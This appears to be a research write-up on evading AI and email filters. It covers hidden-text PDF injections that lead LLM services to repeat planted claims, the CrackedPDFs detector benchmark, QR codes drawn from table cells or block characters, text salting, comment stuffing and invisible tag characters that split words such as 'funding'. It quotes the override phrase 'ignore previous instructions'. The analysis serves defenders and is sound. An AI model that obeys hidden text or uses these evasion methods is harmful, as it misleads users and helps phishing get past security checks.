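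A combination of method, service and task counted as successful if it worked even once in ten attempts, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs with documents that looked the same but whose extracted text matched the visible page, no service produced the planted claim or answer.

The software that converts the PDF seems to matter more than the model that reads the result. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were vulnerable to the same 15 methods. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 methods through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Running a model locally doesn't avoid the problem, because the desktop program still has to extract the text. Ollama passed on false text for 16 of the methods, and LM Studio for 17.

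Tools that read an image of the page resist these attacks better. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tried altered fonts on six AI platforms and found that most of those relying on text extraction were vulnerable, while those using OCR were not. However, users can't easily tell which method a product uses, and it may change from one file to the next. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 methods in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked in a 120-page document with the altered page at the end. The screen showed no sign of a change, but the researchers suspect that the product switches to text extraction for long files to save money.

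### The evidence that extraction throws away

Text extraction usually reduces a PDF to a plain string of characters, which developers call flattening the text. Flattening can discard each word's position, colour and font, along with any setting that made the word invisible. A detector that receives only the string has to assess the document by its wording.

This sometimes works, because a sentence that tells an AI to ignore its instructions is suspicious wherever it appears. But Wermelinger describes how job applicants could use invisible text to exaggerate their experience or job titles. If a CV contains the hidden sentence "I managed a team of twelve", its flattened text is identical to that of a CV where the sentence is visible. No classifier can tell the two apart from that text, because flattening removes the only suspicious thing about the sentence, which is that it was hidden.

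*CrackedPDFs*, published in July 2026, tests whether a detector does better if it examines the file before this happens. The benchmark contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions. The rest are harmless and include "benign confounders", variants of the same base documents as the injected files. Without the confounders, a detector could score well by noticing a side effect of how the researchers produced the injected files.

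The table gives results on 2,919 files that the researchers kept out of training, a third of which contain hidden instructions. F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines precision (the share of flagged files that contain hidden instructions) and recall (the share of files with hidden instructions that the detector flags).

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, using extracted text | 0.390 |
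| Logistic regression, using PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, using PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid, using PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model (TF-IDF), using extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for spotting prompt injections, had a recall of 0.252, so it missed about three quarters of the injected files. The hybrid detector missed 2 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones.

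A simple word-frequency model, which looks only at the words a document contains, got the perfect score. This does not show that examining structure is unnecessary, because the model had learned to recognise the benchmark's own labels, which no real attacker would include. The researchers had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker, with labels for the sample and the type of message, so that they could check that each injection had worked. When they audited the model, they found these markers and other artificial phrases among the words it relied on most. They removed the markers from the text that the hybrid detector received, and an audit found no trace of them in its evidence.

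The hybrid's lead over PromptGuard still exaggerates the value of PDF structure. The hybrid trained on files from the same generator that made the test files, while PromptGuard is a general-purpose classifier without that training. The fairest comparison would be a text-only model trained on the cleaned text, but the results don't include one. The two models that used only structure were fairly weak, so the wording must have contributed a lot to the hybrid's success. That makes sense because many ordinary PDFs contain invisible text, so a detector has to check what the hidden text says as well as whether it exists.

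False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the F1 score suggests. The hybrid flagged 4% of the harmless files, and its accuracy on the matched pairs implies that nearly all of the harmless files it flagged were confounders. If a company received 10,000 PDFs, 10 of them with hidden instructions, the same error rates would produce about 400 false alarms and 10 correct ones. A company's false alarm rate could be much lower or higher, depending on how closely its documents resemble the confounders.

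*CrackedPDFs* does not claim broad real-world robustness. All of its documents are synthetic single pages from fourteen templates, and one program inserted all the hidden text. The researchers also tested the hybrid on attack types they had left out of its training. It did well on several, but did poorly on acrostics, which spell out a message through chosen letters in ordinary-looking text. For these, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark has no scanned documents, and none of its attacks adapt to the detector, though a real attacker could test files against it until one gets through.

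## QR codes drawn from table cells and text characters

PDFs also carry most QR code phishing, in which a scammer sends a square barcode in place of a link. An email filter can read an ordinary link's web address in the source text, then compare it with a list of known phishing sites or open the page and examine it. In a QR code, the address is only a pattern of black and white squares, so a filter that searches the source text for links won't find it.

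Scanning the code also moves the victim to a phone. In *Modern QR code phishing evasion tactics you should know about*, a post from the email security company Sublime Security, Murphy and Lynch point out that IT teams control employees' laptops but not their personal phones. A work laptop might block the phishing page, or at least record the visit. If an employee opens the page on a personal phone over a mobile network, the organisation's security team may never find out.

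### From pictures of codes to codes without pictures

The first wave of these emails used ordinary image files. According to Barracuda's *Novel phishing techniques to evade detection* (2024), a post from another email security company, QR attacks targeted about 1 in 20 mailboxes in the last quarter of 2023. Filter makers adapted their filters to find the images, decode them and check the addresses like any other link.

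Attackers then began to draw QR codes without an image file. Check Point's *The Evolution of QR Code Phishing* (2024) reports more than 600 emails in late May 2024 with codes made from HTML and text characters. In October 2024 Barracuda described two more examples, a fake payroll document and a fake form from the courier DHL. Both used block characters, which are text symbols such as █ that fill all or part of a character's space. On screen the blocks looked like a QR code, though thin lines showed between them in the payroll example.

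Barracuda counts 32 block characters and three ways to encode each one, and concludes that a filter must handle 96 possible combinations. That probably overstates the difficulty, because all three encodings decode to the same character. Any mail program has to decode the message anyway, so a filter that works on the decoded text only has to recognise the 32 characters.

The best-documented campaign using table cells ran from 22 to 26 December 2025. *A phishing campaign with QR codes rendered using an HTML table* (Kopriva, 2026) describes messages that reached the inbox of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. Each message had a few lines of text and a slightly squashed but otherwise normal-looking QR code, made from an HTML table whose empty cells had black or white backgrounds.

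SC Media's *HTML tables facilitate clandestine QR code phishing* gives the table's size as 35 by 35, but a working QR code can't be that size. Standard codes have 21 squares on each side, or 25, 29 and so on in steps of four, which rules out 35. The markup that Kopriva published sets the table at 180 pixels wide and each cell at 4 pixels, which makes 45 by 45. The first row also starts with seven black cells and a white one, which matches the seven-square marker in that corner of every QR code.

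Nearly all the web addresses in this campaign included the recipient's email address, so each recipient got a different code. A filter that stored one table would not recognise the next. But all the codes led to the same domain, so a filter that decoded one could have blocked the rest.

Barracuda reported the same method in January 2026. SmarterMSP's *From QR code deception to callback phishing and more*, a post on a site for companies that manage other firms' IT, describes its use with Tycoon, also called Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit that criminals rent by subscription. The emails contain little more than an instruction to scan the code with a phone, and the code leads to a Tycoon phishing page. Kopriva doesn't name a kit, so the close timing doesn't establish that the December campaign also used Tycoon.

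The SmarterMSP post recommends multifactor authentication, where a login needs something besides a password, such as a code from an app. This advice is weak against the Tycoon2FA kit, which Microsoft says tries to defeat multifactor authentication by placing the attacker between the victim and the real login page. The victim types the password and code into a fake page, which passes both to the real one and lets the attacker into the account. Methods that resist phishing, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine site, are a much better defence.

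In June 2026 Kaspersky (2026) warned about phishing emails containing QR codes made of text characters. The emails claim that a business partner has sent a confidential document to sign through DocuSign, and the code leads to a fake page that asks for the victim's work login. Kaspersky presents the tactic as newly identified, although Check Point and Barracuda had described it in 2024. Its longer post, *A lost art finds its way into phishing emails*, more cautiously says that attackers have "rediscovered" text art, which spammers used in the 2000s to disguise words that would trigger filters. The post adds that phishers once hid links in images to avoid link scanning but now draw images in text to avoid image scanning.

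Kaspersky and Barracuda both sell email filters, and neither says how many filters the codes got past. Kaspersky says its own product already blocks text art. The December messages reached a real inbox, which is some evidence that the method works, but Kopriva doesn't say which filter, if any, had checked them.

### What a language model receives

Suppose an email draws a capital T with a three-by-three table. The top row is black, and so is the middle cell of each row below it. A tool that strips out the markup loses the T, because the cells contain no text. A tool that keeps the HTML gives the model all nine cells and their colours, and a capable model could probably work out the letter.

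A QR code is much harder to read because its squares don't form letters. A black square stands for 1 and a white square for 0, and in most web addresses eight squares make up one character. The letter "h", which starts nearly every full web address, is 01101000, so its squares would be white, black, black, white, black, white, white, white. QR codes also use a mask, which flips squares in a regular pattern to break up large areas of one colour. If the mask flips every other square, starting with the first, the "h" becomes black, black, white, white, white, white, black, white.

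The squares for one character are also spread over several rows, because the data runs up and down the grid in columns two squares wide and goes around the corner markers. A code as large as the December one also divides the data into blocks, mixes them together and adds extra squares for correcting errors. The model has to undo all of this before it can read any of the address.

The December table would have 2,025 cells. At 48 characters of markup per cell, that is about 97,000 characters for an email with a few lines of visible text. Length alone can make a tool fail, as sometimes happened when Khodayari and colleagues gave models the full HTML of web pages.

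Block characters give the model more information than table cells do, since they are text and remain when a tool strips the markup. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Generation of Malicious QR Codes Uncovered by Researchers* gives the size of one of Barracuda's examples as 49 by 49, or 2,401 positions. A model that receives 49 lines of blocks can easily tell that they form some kind of picture. But the lines may not arrive intact. In the DHL example the white squares were spaces, and many programs shorten a run of spaces to a single one when cleaning up text. The columns then no longer line up, so even a perfect decoder couldn't recover the address.

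With the full markup and permission to run code, a strong model could redraw the grid as an image and pass it to an ordinary QR decoder. The leading models in Tritium's font experiment did something similar when they had tools and time. It's unclear how often an assistant would try this on an email, because the reports from Kopriva, Barracuda and Kaspersky cover filters and don't test language models.

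A tool can flag these emails without decoding the address, since few legitimate emails contain two thousand empty coloured cells. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, says that a code made of text characters is "almost certainly a phishing attempt" or a lure to a malicious address. This seems right for an email that asks for a work login, but less so for text in general, because programs that run in a terminal often print QR codes in block characters, and a developer might paste one into a message. Codes drawn from table cells are hardest to detect for a tool that strips all markup, because it receives only a short note asking the reader to scan a code, and the same note could accompany a harmless image.

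### How common these codes are

Microsoft publishes the most detailed counts of QR phishing. The table's figures for February and May are calculated from the percentage changes Microsoft reported for the first and second quarters of 2026.

| Month in 2026 | QR phishing attacks | In PDF attachments | In Word attachments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.6 million | 65% | 31% |
| February | about 12.1 million | not given | not given |
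| March | 18.7 million | 70% | 24% |
| April | 17.4 million | 79% | about 20% |
| May | about 10.7 million | 59% | 38% |
| June | 8.3 million | 58% | 40% |

In early March, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit worked with Europol and industry partners to disrupt Tycoon2FA, seizing 330 domains, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). Microsoft lists the fall in QR phishing as one of the operation's effects.

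The operation clearly hurt Tycoon2FA, but it can't directly explain most of the fall in QR phishing. The kit's share of QR campaigns was 20% in March and 14% in June. If the same shares apply to individual messages, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 3.7 million QR attacks in March and 1.2 million in June, a drop of 2.5 million, while the total fell by more than 10 million. The monthly pattern also fits a direct effect poorly, since March was the peak and April was only 7% lower. Other criminals may have become more cautious after the seizure, or some large campaigns may have ended.

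QR phishing declined again in the third quarter and stayed far below its peak from earlier in the year, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (November 2026), even though total email threats rose 41% between August and September, to nearly 3 billion. Microsoft detected about 21,000 messages linked to Tycoon2FA in July, down from 8.9 million in February.

Kaspersky (2025) detected 46,969 phishing emails with QR codes in August 2025 and 249,723 in November. These totals are far below Microsoft's because each company counts only the mail it scans, so neither set of figures measures QR phishing as a whole.

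These counts also include only what the companies caught. Hackread's *Quish Splash QR Code Phishing Campaign Hits 1.6 Million Users* describes a campaign from February and March 2026 in which, according to the research firm 7AI, dozens of emails reached inboxes undetected by Microsoft Defender.

These figures all cover QR codes in general, and nobody seems to have published the share that are imageless. In March, 5% of the QR attacks Microsoft detected, or about 940,000 messages, had the code in the body of the email rather than in an attachment. That is a rough upper limit on how many of the detected attacks used imageless codes in the body. Between April and June, the share with codes in the body was close to zero.

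Microsoft's near-zero figure is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's statement, around the same time, that it was seeing more and more codes made of text characters. The two companies could both be right, since they protect different customers, or Microsoft's count may miss these codes. Microsoft describes QR phishing as the use of "image-based QR codes", and a system that looks for images would record few imageless codes even if many arrived. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the method is rare. The only count of imageless codes in these reports is Check Point's, of about 600 emails from May 2024, far fewer than Microsoft's monthly totals.

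### Decoding the code from the drawn message

A filter can find these codes by rendering the email as a mail program would, taking a screenshot, and decoding any QR code in it. This works whether the code was made from an image, a table or text characters. Barracuda recommends this when a filter flags a possible text-based code, and suggests passing the screenshot to an OCR engine. However, OCR recognises letters, so the filter needs a QR decoder. A multimodal model may not be enough either, because it can detect that the email contains a QR code but usually needs a separate program to extract the address.

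Some filters already analyze how a message looks when rendered. INKY, another email security company, says in *Combatting Malicious QR Codes with Computer Vision* that it has added protection against QR codes made of tables and Unicode characters, a technique it had already seen in fake Microsoft logos.

Rendering the message also helps with codes that attackers split into separate images, since the pieces join up on the screen. It helps less with nested codes, where one code sits inside another. *New tricks with QR codes*, a notice from the German university RPTU, explains that a phone reads one code or the other depending largely on its distance from the screen, while a security system tries to read the whole pattern. In attacks that Barracuda observed, one code led somewhere harmless, such as a search engine, and the other led to a malicious site. *Dual-Module QR Codes* (Legere, 2026)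 describes a code that can pass as an ordinary one with a harmless address. So even when a filter decodes a code successfully, it may not get the same address as the victim.

The filter also has to render attachments. PDFs and Word files carried 98% of the QR attacks that Microsoft detected in June, so a filter that renders only the email body would miss nearly all of them. Checking attachments requires rendering every page of each one, which takes far more computing than a single screenshot.

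After extracting the correct address, the filter still has to determine whether it is malicious. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers typically use a redirect instead of putting the phishing site's address in the code. Some redirects exploit a flaw in a legitimate website that lets anyone forward visitors elsewhere. The phone's link preview may then show the legitimate website's name, which makes the common advice to check the preview less reliable.

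In a case reported by the email security company IRONSCALES, a scanner decoded the address from a QR code in a PDF but wrongly judged it clean. Another part of the company's system quarantined the email after six minutes because the sender had failed authentication checks and the attachment looked risky. IRONSCALES has an interest in praising its own product, but the case is still a good argument for checking the whole message as well as the address.

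Following the web address to the final page is more thorough, but automated scanners may not reach that page. Tycoon2FA puts fake CAPTCHA pages, which ask visitors to prove they are human, in front of its phishing pages. In a campaign like the one in December, opening the web address could also tell the attacker that the message had arrived, because the web address includes the recipient's email address.

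The last page the victim reaches may even be genuine. In August 2026, Microsoft saw a campaign that sent legal organisations personalised salary documents whose QR codes led to device code phishing. In this attack, the criminal starts a login on their own device, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the real login page. A filter that checked that page would find nothing wrong.

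## Phishing emails with hidden filler text and split words

Some phishers try to get past text filters by adding hundreds of harmless words that recipients never see, or by putting invisible characters inside the words that filters look for. Two large campaigns used these methods in 2026. One padded fake retail offers with hidden stories, and the other used invisible characters to split words such as "funding" in offers of business loans.

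### Six suspicious words among 420

In July 2026 Barracuda reported detecting more than a million phishing emails since April that advertised reward points, gift cards and similar offers with an urgent deadline. Recipients saw only the promotion, but the source text also contained random stories, chat and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "task". This technique, called text salting, most easily fools filters that judge a message by its proportion of suspicious words.

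If 6 words in a 20-word message are suspicious, such as "rewards", "expires" and "card", the proportion of suspicious words is 30%. Adding 400 harmless hidden words lowers it to 1.4%. A filter that blocks anything above 10% would stop the original message but deliver the padded one, though the two look identical on the screen.

Most statistical filters are less crude than this. A common method, naive Bayes, divides each word's frequency in unwanted mail by its frequency in legitimate mail, then multiplies these ratios together. A word equally common in both has a ratio of 1, so adding 400 such words would change nothing. The filler has to consist of words that are more common in legitimate mail. If each of the 6 suspicious words is ten times as common in phishing as in legitimate mail, their ratios multiply to a million. Twenty hidden words that are each twice as common in legitimate mail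 would cancel that, because 2 to the 20th power is also about a million. This may be why the filler includes "notes" and "task", which are common in office email.

Attackers can copy text that filters have already let through, even though they can't look up a filter's ratios. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, a Sublime Security post by Bertiger and Wescott, describes a fake cloud storage notice that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter at a font size of zero. They think the attacker chose the newsletter because filters hadn't marked it as spam. The newsletter is full of phrases like "limited time offer", so adding its text would do little to lower a count of suspicious words. Copying it makes more sense against a model that compares the whole message with mail it has learned to accept.

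Their other example is a health insurance lure with a hidden scene in which three colleagues revise a guide. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, which dates the post to 5 May 2026, calls the hidden text "a whole romance novel", but the passage is only about 340 words long. Bertiger and Wescott trace it to a romance novel online, although its calm discussion of whether a guide is clear enough reads at least as much like filler generated by a language model. Barracuda's post stresses that AI can write endless normal-sounding paragraphs for free, so every email can have its own story.

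*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, reports tests of visible filler against a phishing detector. The detector caught 99.7% of unaltered phishing emails. When the testers added harmless words such as "meeting" and "thanks", it caught 99.0% with the words at the end and 95.9% with the words at the start. Using a language model to rewrite the emails as polished business prose reduced detection further, to 88.0%. A 400-word story used as filler might well reduce detection more than a few added words. But an attacker who gets good results from rewriting the visible message has less need for salting, and a rewritten message has no hidden text for a filter to find.

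### Several ways of hiding the same text

The emails in the campaign Barracuda described used styling to hide their filler text in three ways at once: it cropped the visible area to nothing, set the text's height to zero, and moved the text thousands of pixels off the screen. Barracuda explains that security tools often force hidden text to appear, but a tool that undoes one of these methods still leaves the other two in place.

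The extra methods also keep the story hidden if a recipient's mail program ignores one of the styling rules. But a detector that looks for hidden text needs to recognise only one of the methods, so each added method gives it another chance to catch the email.

A detector that looks for hidden content has to allow for ordinary emails that hide things. *Too salty to handle*, a post by Cisco's threat research team, Talos, lists several legitimate reasons for hiding content. Marketing emails hide tiny images that let the sender track when someone opens the message. Some emails carry one layout for phones and another for computers, and hide whichever doesn't fit the screen. Many also contain a hidden preheader, the preview text that an inbox shows after the subject.

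Talos searched about a month of emails from the summer of 2025 for simple styling rules that hide text, and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. The sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, so it leaned towards messages that Cisco's filter had first misclassified. The difference in ordinary mail could be larger or smaller.

Attackers also use hidden filler to confuse a filter's language detection. One email that posed as the American tool retailer Harbor Freight had visible text in English and hidden words in French, which Talos says confused Microsoft's filter. A filter that applies different rules to each language could then check an English scam with French rules.

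### Why hidden filler can mislead a language model

A language model doesn't calculate a percentage of bad words, so the ratio of 6 in 420 doesn't apply to it directly. But the hidden story causes a similar problem, because the model bases its assessment on everything in its input, and most of that input is the story. If nothing marks the story as invisible, the model could reasonably summarize the email as a friendly update with a gift card offer attached.

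Barracuda says that language models often process an email's source without distinguishing the text the recipient can see from the text that is hidden, unless a developer has trained or instructed them to ignore hidden content. As with hidden text on web pages, the full HTML at least contains clues that the story is invisible, but stripping the markup removes them.

A small test by Talos shows that having the HTML isn't always enough. The researchers took a phishing email that posed as Outlook and gave its whole source to GPT-4o mini. The model labelled the email's tone "neutral", and after they added a very small amount of hidden text, it answered "positive". With another piece of hidden text, its account of what the email wanted changed from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". (Talos calls the tone "intent" and the request "sentiment", which looks like a mix-up.)

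The test used only one email, with filler that the researchers chose, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even when it was new. The model rated the email's tone, not whether it was phishing, so the change from "neutral" to "positive" matters only if a filter gives a lot of weight to tone. Talos describes the effect of salting on email defences as underexplored, which seems fair.

Bertiger and Wescott think hidden text could change the verdict if it is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak. The cloud storage email had strong warning signs, including a first-time sender and suspicious-looking links. Sublime's system flagged both emails, and its AI analyst identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters.

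They call this a form of indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text in both emails contains no instructions, so it is evasion, like LayerX's BioShock page. A tool that searches emails for commands to an AI would find nothing in either message. Bertiger and Wescott say that commands like "ignore previous instructions" make up less than 1% of what they see.

Barracuda's figure of a million emails counts those that its own systems detected. The company gives no delivery rate for them and no test of any named filter, so the figure is good evidence that attackers think salting is worth the effort but weak evidence that they are right. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents misreports these detections as successful evasions in its title, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*. The monitor labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

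### Padding that nobody could mistake for a story

Filler might also work through its length alone. *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026) describes a July 2026 message with a fake SharePoint page attached. The file was 2,589 kilobytes, but the working page was only about 11 kilobytes once decoded. Nearly all the rest was a comment, which browsers don't display, containing more than 430,000 copies of the letter X. The attacker had also encoded each character as six characters, so the padding came to about 97% of the file.

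A block of Xs doesn't resemble a friendly email, but Kopriva suggests that it might still dilute the malicious part in a model that averages over the whole file. Kopriva thinks the padding is more likely meant to exhaust any time or character limit an AI scanner has for each message, so that the scanner stops early or skips the file. KnowBe4 had described something similar earlier in the year, with some products releasing a long message instead of delaying it indefinitely.

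The placement of the padding doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it came after the working page. A scanner that stopped after the first 50 kilobytes of decoded text would have read all of the malicious part. The trick would work only on a scanner that rejects long files outright or stops without returning a verdict. Kopriva calls the whole explanation "informed speculation", and a client's email filter caught the message.

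### An invisible character in the middle of "funding"

The campaign Microsoft found used much less hidden content, often a single character per word. Microsoft came across it while looking for something else, as Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag characters", which are invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. They were meant for labelling the language of a text, a use that the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* now lists as deprecated. AI security researchers made them well known as a way to hide instructions to AI models, a technique called ASCII smuggling. Microsoft therefore built a signature, a rule that flags matching messages, to find emails containing tag characters.

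The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers found no hidden instructions in a sample of these messages. The emails offered business loans and credit lines, and the sender had put an invisible tag space inside the words most likely to alert a filter. For example, the recipient saw "funding", but the source text had a tag space between "fun" and "ding".

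A keyword filter compares characters one at a time, so it misses "funding" when a tag character is inserted before the "d", just as it would miss "fun ding" with a visible space. Most fonts and programs draw nothing for a tag character, so the phishers didn't need to add a story or change the styling.

Phishing emails can hide words from text filters by splitting them with characters that the reader doesn't see. Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) tracked a steady rise in the use of two such characters, the soft hyphen, which marks a place where a word may break at the end of a line, and the word joiner, which prevents a break. The SANS Internet Storm Center found soft hyphens in the subject line of a phishing email in October 2025, which it considered unusual because attackers mostly put them in the body. Talos shows an email with zero-width characters between the letters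 of the brand name Norton LifeLock. Senders can also split words with zero-size text, as spammers did in 2003. Barracuda describes a message that displays "Your password expired" but has random text stored in the middle of "password".

The loan campaign was unusually large. Microsoft counted between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday in the first phase and almost none at weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May, but a low level of activity continued into June.

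TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 February in a chart caption and 26 February in the text. The dates are probably compatible, because the chart covers only a week on either side of 9 February. The peak within that fortnight would be 11 February, and the peak for the whole period would be 26 February, with 2.37 million.

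The campaign began before it used tag characters. According to TNW, the security company Fortra documented it in September 2025, when it targeted people applying for loans through the US Small Business Administration. It continued after the tag characters disappeared, so the sender evidently didn't depend on them.

### What happens to a model's tokens

Microsoft thinks keyword filters are probably not the main target. Many modern filters use machine learning. For most language models and many classifiers, a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model learns from examples what each number tends to mean in context.

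A common word like "funding" is probably a single token. If a model was trained on phishing emails, that token would appear many times in its training data, often near "approved" and "apply now". When the word contains an invisible tag space, the tokenizer might produce a token for "fun", one or more for the tag space, and one for "ding". A tag space takes four bytes in UTF-8, so a tokenizer that handles rare characters byte by byte could need four tokens for it. The token "fun" has nothing to do with loans, and the full sequence would appear rarely or never in the training data.

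*Out of Sight* (2026), a study that uses invisible characters to protect websites from AI crawlers, confirms that such characters can still become tokens and affect what a model receives. The model may read the email correctly anyway, because the words around the split one are intact, and the loan emails had plenty of them. A large model can also often guess that "fun" and "ding" were meant to be "funding". A small classifier that relies on a few key words is more likely to misclassify the email.

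Nobody seems to have measured how this campaign's emails affect a particular model. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares how models behave with different tokenizers, tested a related change. It replaced ordinary letters in questions to the models with decorative Unicode versions, such as circled or extra-wide letters. Accuracy fell by 58% to 62%, relative to plain text, with the tokenizers of GPT-2, ByT5, TokenMonster and Tekken. It fell by only 9% with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts the decorative letters to plain ones first.

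Those tests changed visible letters throughout the questions or answers, while the loan emails had an invisible character in a few words, so the large drops are a poor estimate of the effect of one tag space. The gap between XGLM and the other models is more useful because it shows how much a model can gain from cleaning the text before tokenizing it.

### More than 99% flagged without the trick

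Microsoft says that its other layers of protection flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on detection of the tag characters. Those layers check the reputation of the sender and any links, look for brand impersonation, verify where the message came from, and classify its content. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and read it with OCR.

TNW concludes that the evasion failed, which seems right for Microsoft's customers. But on the busiest day, 1% of the messages would be 23,700, so a fair number could have depended on other detection, such as the signature. Microsoft also doesn't compare the emails with the same emails in plain spelling, so the effect of the tag characters is unknown. If the layers would have flagged 99.9% of the plain versions, the characters helped the sender a little, and if they would have flagged 99%, the characters did nothing. Microsoft's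 figure does show that its filter had enough other evidence. A filter that relied mostly on keywords might have done much worse.

The sender also tried to weaken some of that other evidence. The emails used about 150 disposable domains on the first day, with names made from different combinations of a few words like "capital", "boost" and "funding". They were sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing platform that replaces links in its customers' messages with links through its own tracking domains. A filter may accept the emails because of the platform's good reputation.

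ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique and that its moderation system gives messages the same verdict with or without invisible characters. But its platform carried the campaign's emails for three months, so the system may often have let them through even without the invisible characters.

Tag characters, which were meant to make the emails look harmless, also made them easier to find. Almost no ordinary email contains these characters, so Microsoft could use them as a reliable signature. The finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the messages the signature flagged.

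However, most of the signature's matches before the campaign began on 9 February were harmless. They came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding test messages. A match on 9 February was almost certainly part of the campaign, but until then a filter that blocked every message with tag characters would have blocked mostly harmless ones. A sudden rise in matches was a better warning, as was the combination of tag characters and finance-themed domains, which Microsoft recommends looking for.

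### Normalisation and the Welsh flag

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". Normalisation converts different ways of storing the same text into one standard form. Here, the filter removes invisible characters before it looks for keywords or passes the text to a model. Removing the tag space between "fun" and "ding" restores the word "funding", so the keyword filter, the tokenizer and the classifier all work as usual. The same step removes instructions to AI assistants written in tag characters.

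"Normalization" can refer to several different procedures, which can mislead a developer. XGLM's tokenizer uses a standard one called NFKC, which turns wide or circled letters into plain ones but leaves tag characters, zero-width spaces and soft hyphens in place. A system that applies only NFKC would still receive the split word. Removing the invisible characters takes an extra rule, and a developer can check for that rule by sending a test message with a split word through the system.

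If the filter removes tag characters as soon as a message arrives, it loses the evidence that they were there. It should first record which invisible characters it found and where, then clean the text for later steps.

A filter also can't treat every invisible character as a fault. Persian uses one zero-width character in normal spelling, and many emojis use another to join several pictures into one. The filter can remove invisible characters from a copy of the message and analyze that copy, so the recipient's version isn't damaged.

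The first version of Microsoft's signature matched any tag character, so it repeatedly caught legitimate emails containing the flags of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode has no single character for these flags. An email stores the Welsh flag as a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls", for Great Britain and Wales, and one more that marks the end. Programs that support the sequence display the Welsh flag, but if a filter stripped the tag characters from the delivered message, the recipient would see a black flag.

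Microsoft excluded these flags from the signature. Such an exception has to be narrow, because if a filter ignored every message containing a Welsh flag, an attacker could add one to each email and split as many words as they liked. A filter can avoid this by ignoring only the exact sequences for the three flags and still checking the rest of the message.

### The measured effect in 386 phishing emails

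Reports from security companies tend to describe the campaigns that stand out. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often each method appears in a sample of 386 phishing emails from 2024. People had reported the emails to Signal Spam, a French organisation, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that they were phishing. An analyst compared each email's source text with its rendered view.

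The researchers then ran every email through SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds and subtracts points for features of a message and by default marks it as spam at 5 points. They used a regression to estimate how the score changed with each method, holding the others constant. They coded the presence of a method as +1 and its absence as −1, so the table doubles the published coefficients to give the difference in score between an email with the method and one without it.

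| Method | Emails | Share | Difference in spam score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text in an image | 181 | 47% | −0.6 | −1.2 to 0.0 |
| Base64 encoding | 120 | 31% | −1.9 | −2.6 to −1.3 |
| Invalid HTML | 111 | 29% | +2.2 | +1.3 to +3.1 |
| Different text in the plain-text version | 81 | 21% | −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.4 |
| Invisible meaningful text | 59 | 15% | +1.7 | −2.6 to +9.4 |
| Long invisible random strings | 58 | 15% | +1.9 | −5.7 to +6.6 |
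| HTML tags in capitals | 20 | 5% | 0.0 | −1.7 to +1.6 |
| Words split with HTML tags | 16 | 4% | +0.2 | −1.4 to +1.7 |
| Lookalike letters | 1 | 0.3% | too few to estimate | |
| Harmful content only in an attachment | 1 | 0.3% | too few to estimate | |

Hidden text was fairly common. About 31% of the emails with random strings also had meaningful hidden text, which implies that about a quarter of the sample had at least one of the two. The meaningful text often came from news articles, Wikipedia or real order confirmations. Split words were much rarer, but the count covers only words broken up with HTML tags.

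The researchers found that neither kind of hidden text had a statistically significant effect on the score, and nor did split words. The best estimate is that hidden text made an email look slightly more like spam, but the intervals are wide enough to include a reduction that would help an attacker or a large increase. Only base64 encoding clearly lowered the score, by about 2 points out of the 5 needed to mark a message as spam. Putting text in an image had a small, barely significant effect. Invalid HTML raised the score, probably because SpamAssassin has rules that penalise it.

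The plain-text method also creates a rendering gap, but without hidden styling. An email can carry both a plain-text and an HTML version of its message, and most mail programs display the HTML. In 81 of the emails, the phishing message was only in the HTML, while the plain-text version held something harmless or unrelated. A tool that reads the plain-text version because it is shorter and cleaner would analyse a message that most recipients never see. The most notable pairing in the study combined this method with text in an image, which leaves few words to check even in the HTML version.

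The study provides limited evidence about the campaigns of 2026. People had reported these emails after receiving them, so the sample probably underrepresents phishing that filters stopped. The researchers scored the 2024 emails with SpamAssassin rules from 2025, which gave the filter's maintainers some time to catch up. The regression measures only association, and attackers who use base64 might also do other things that lower the score.

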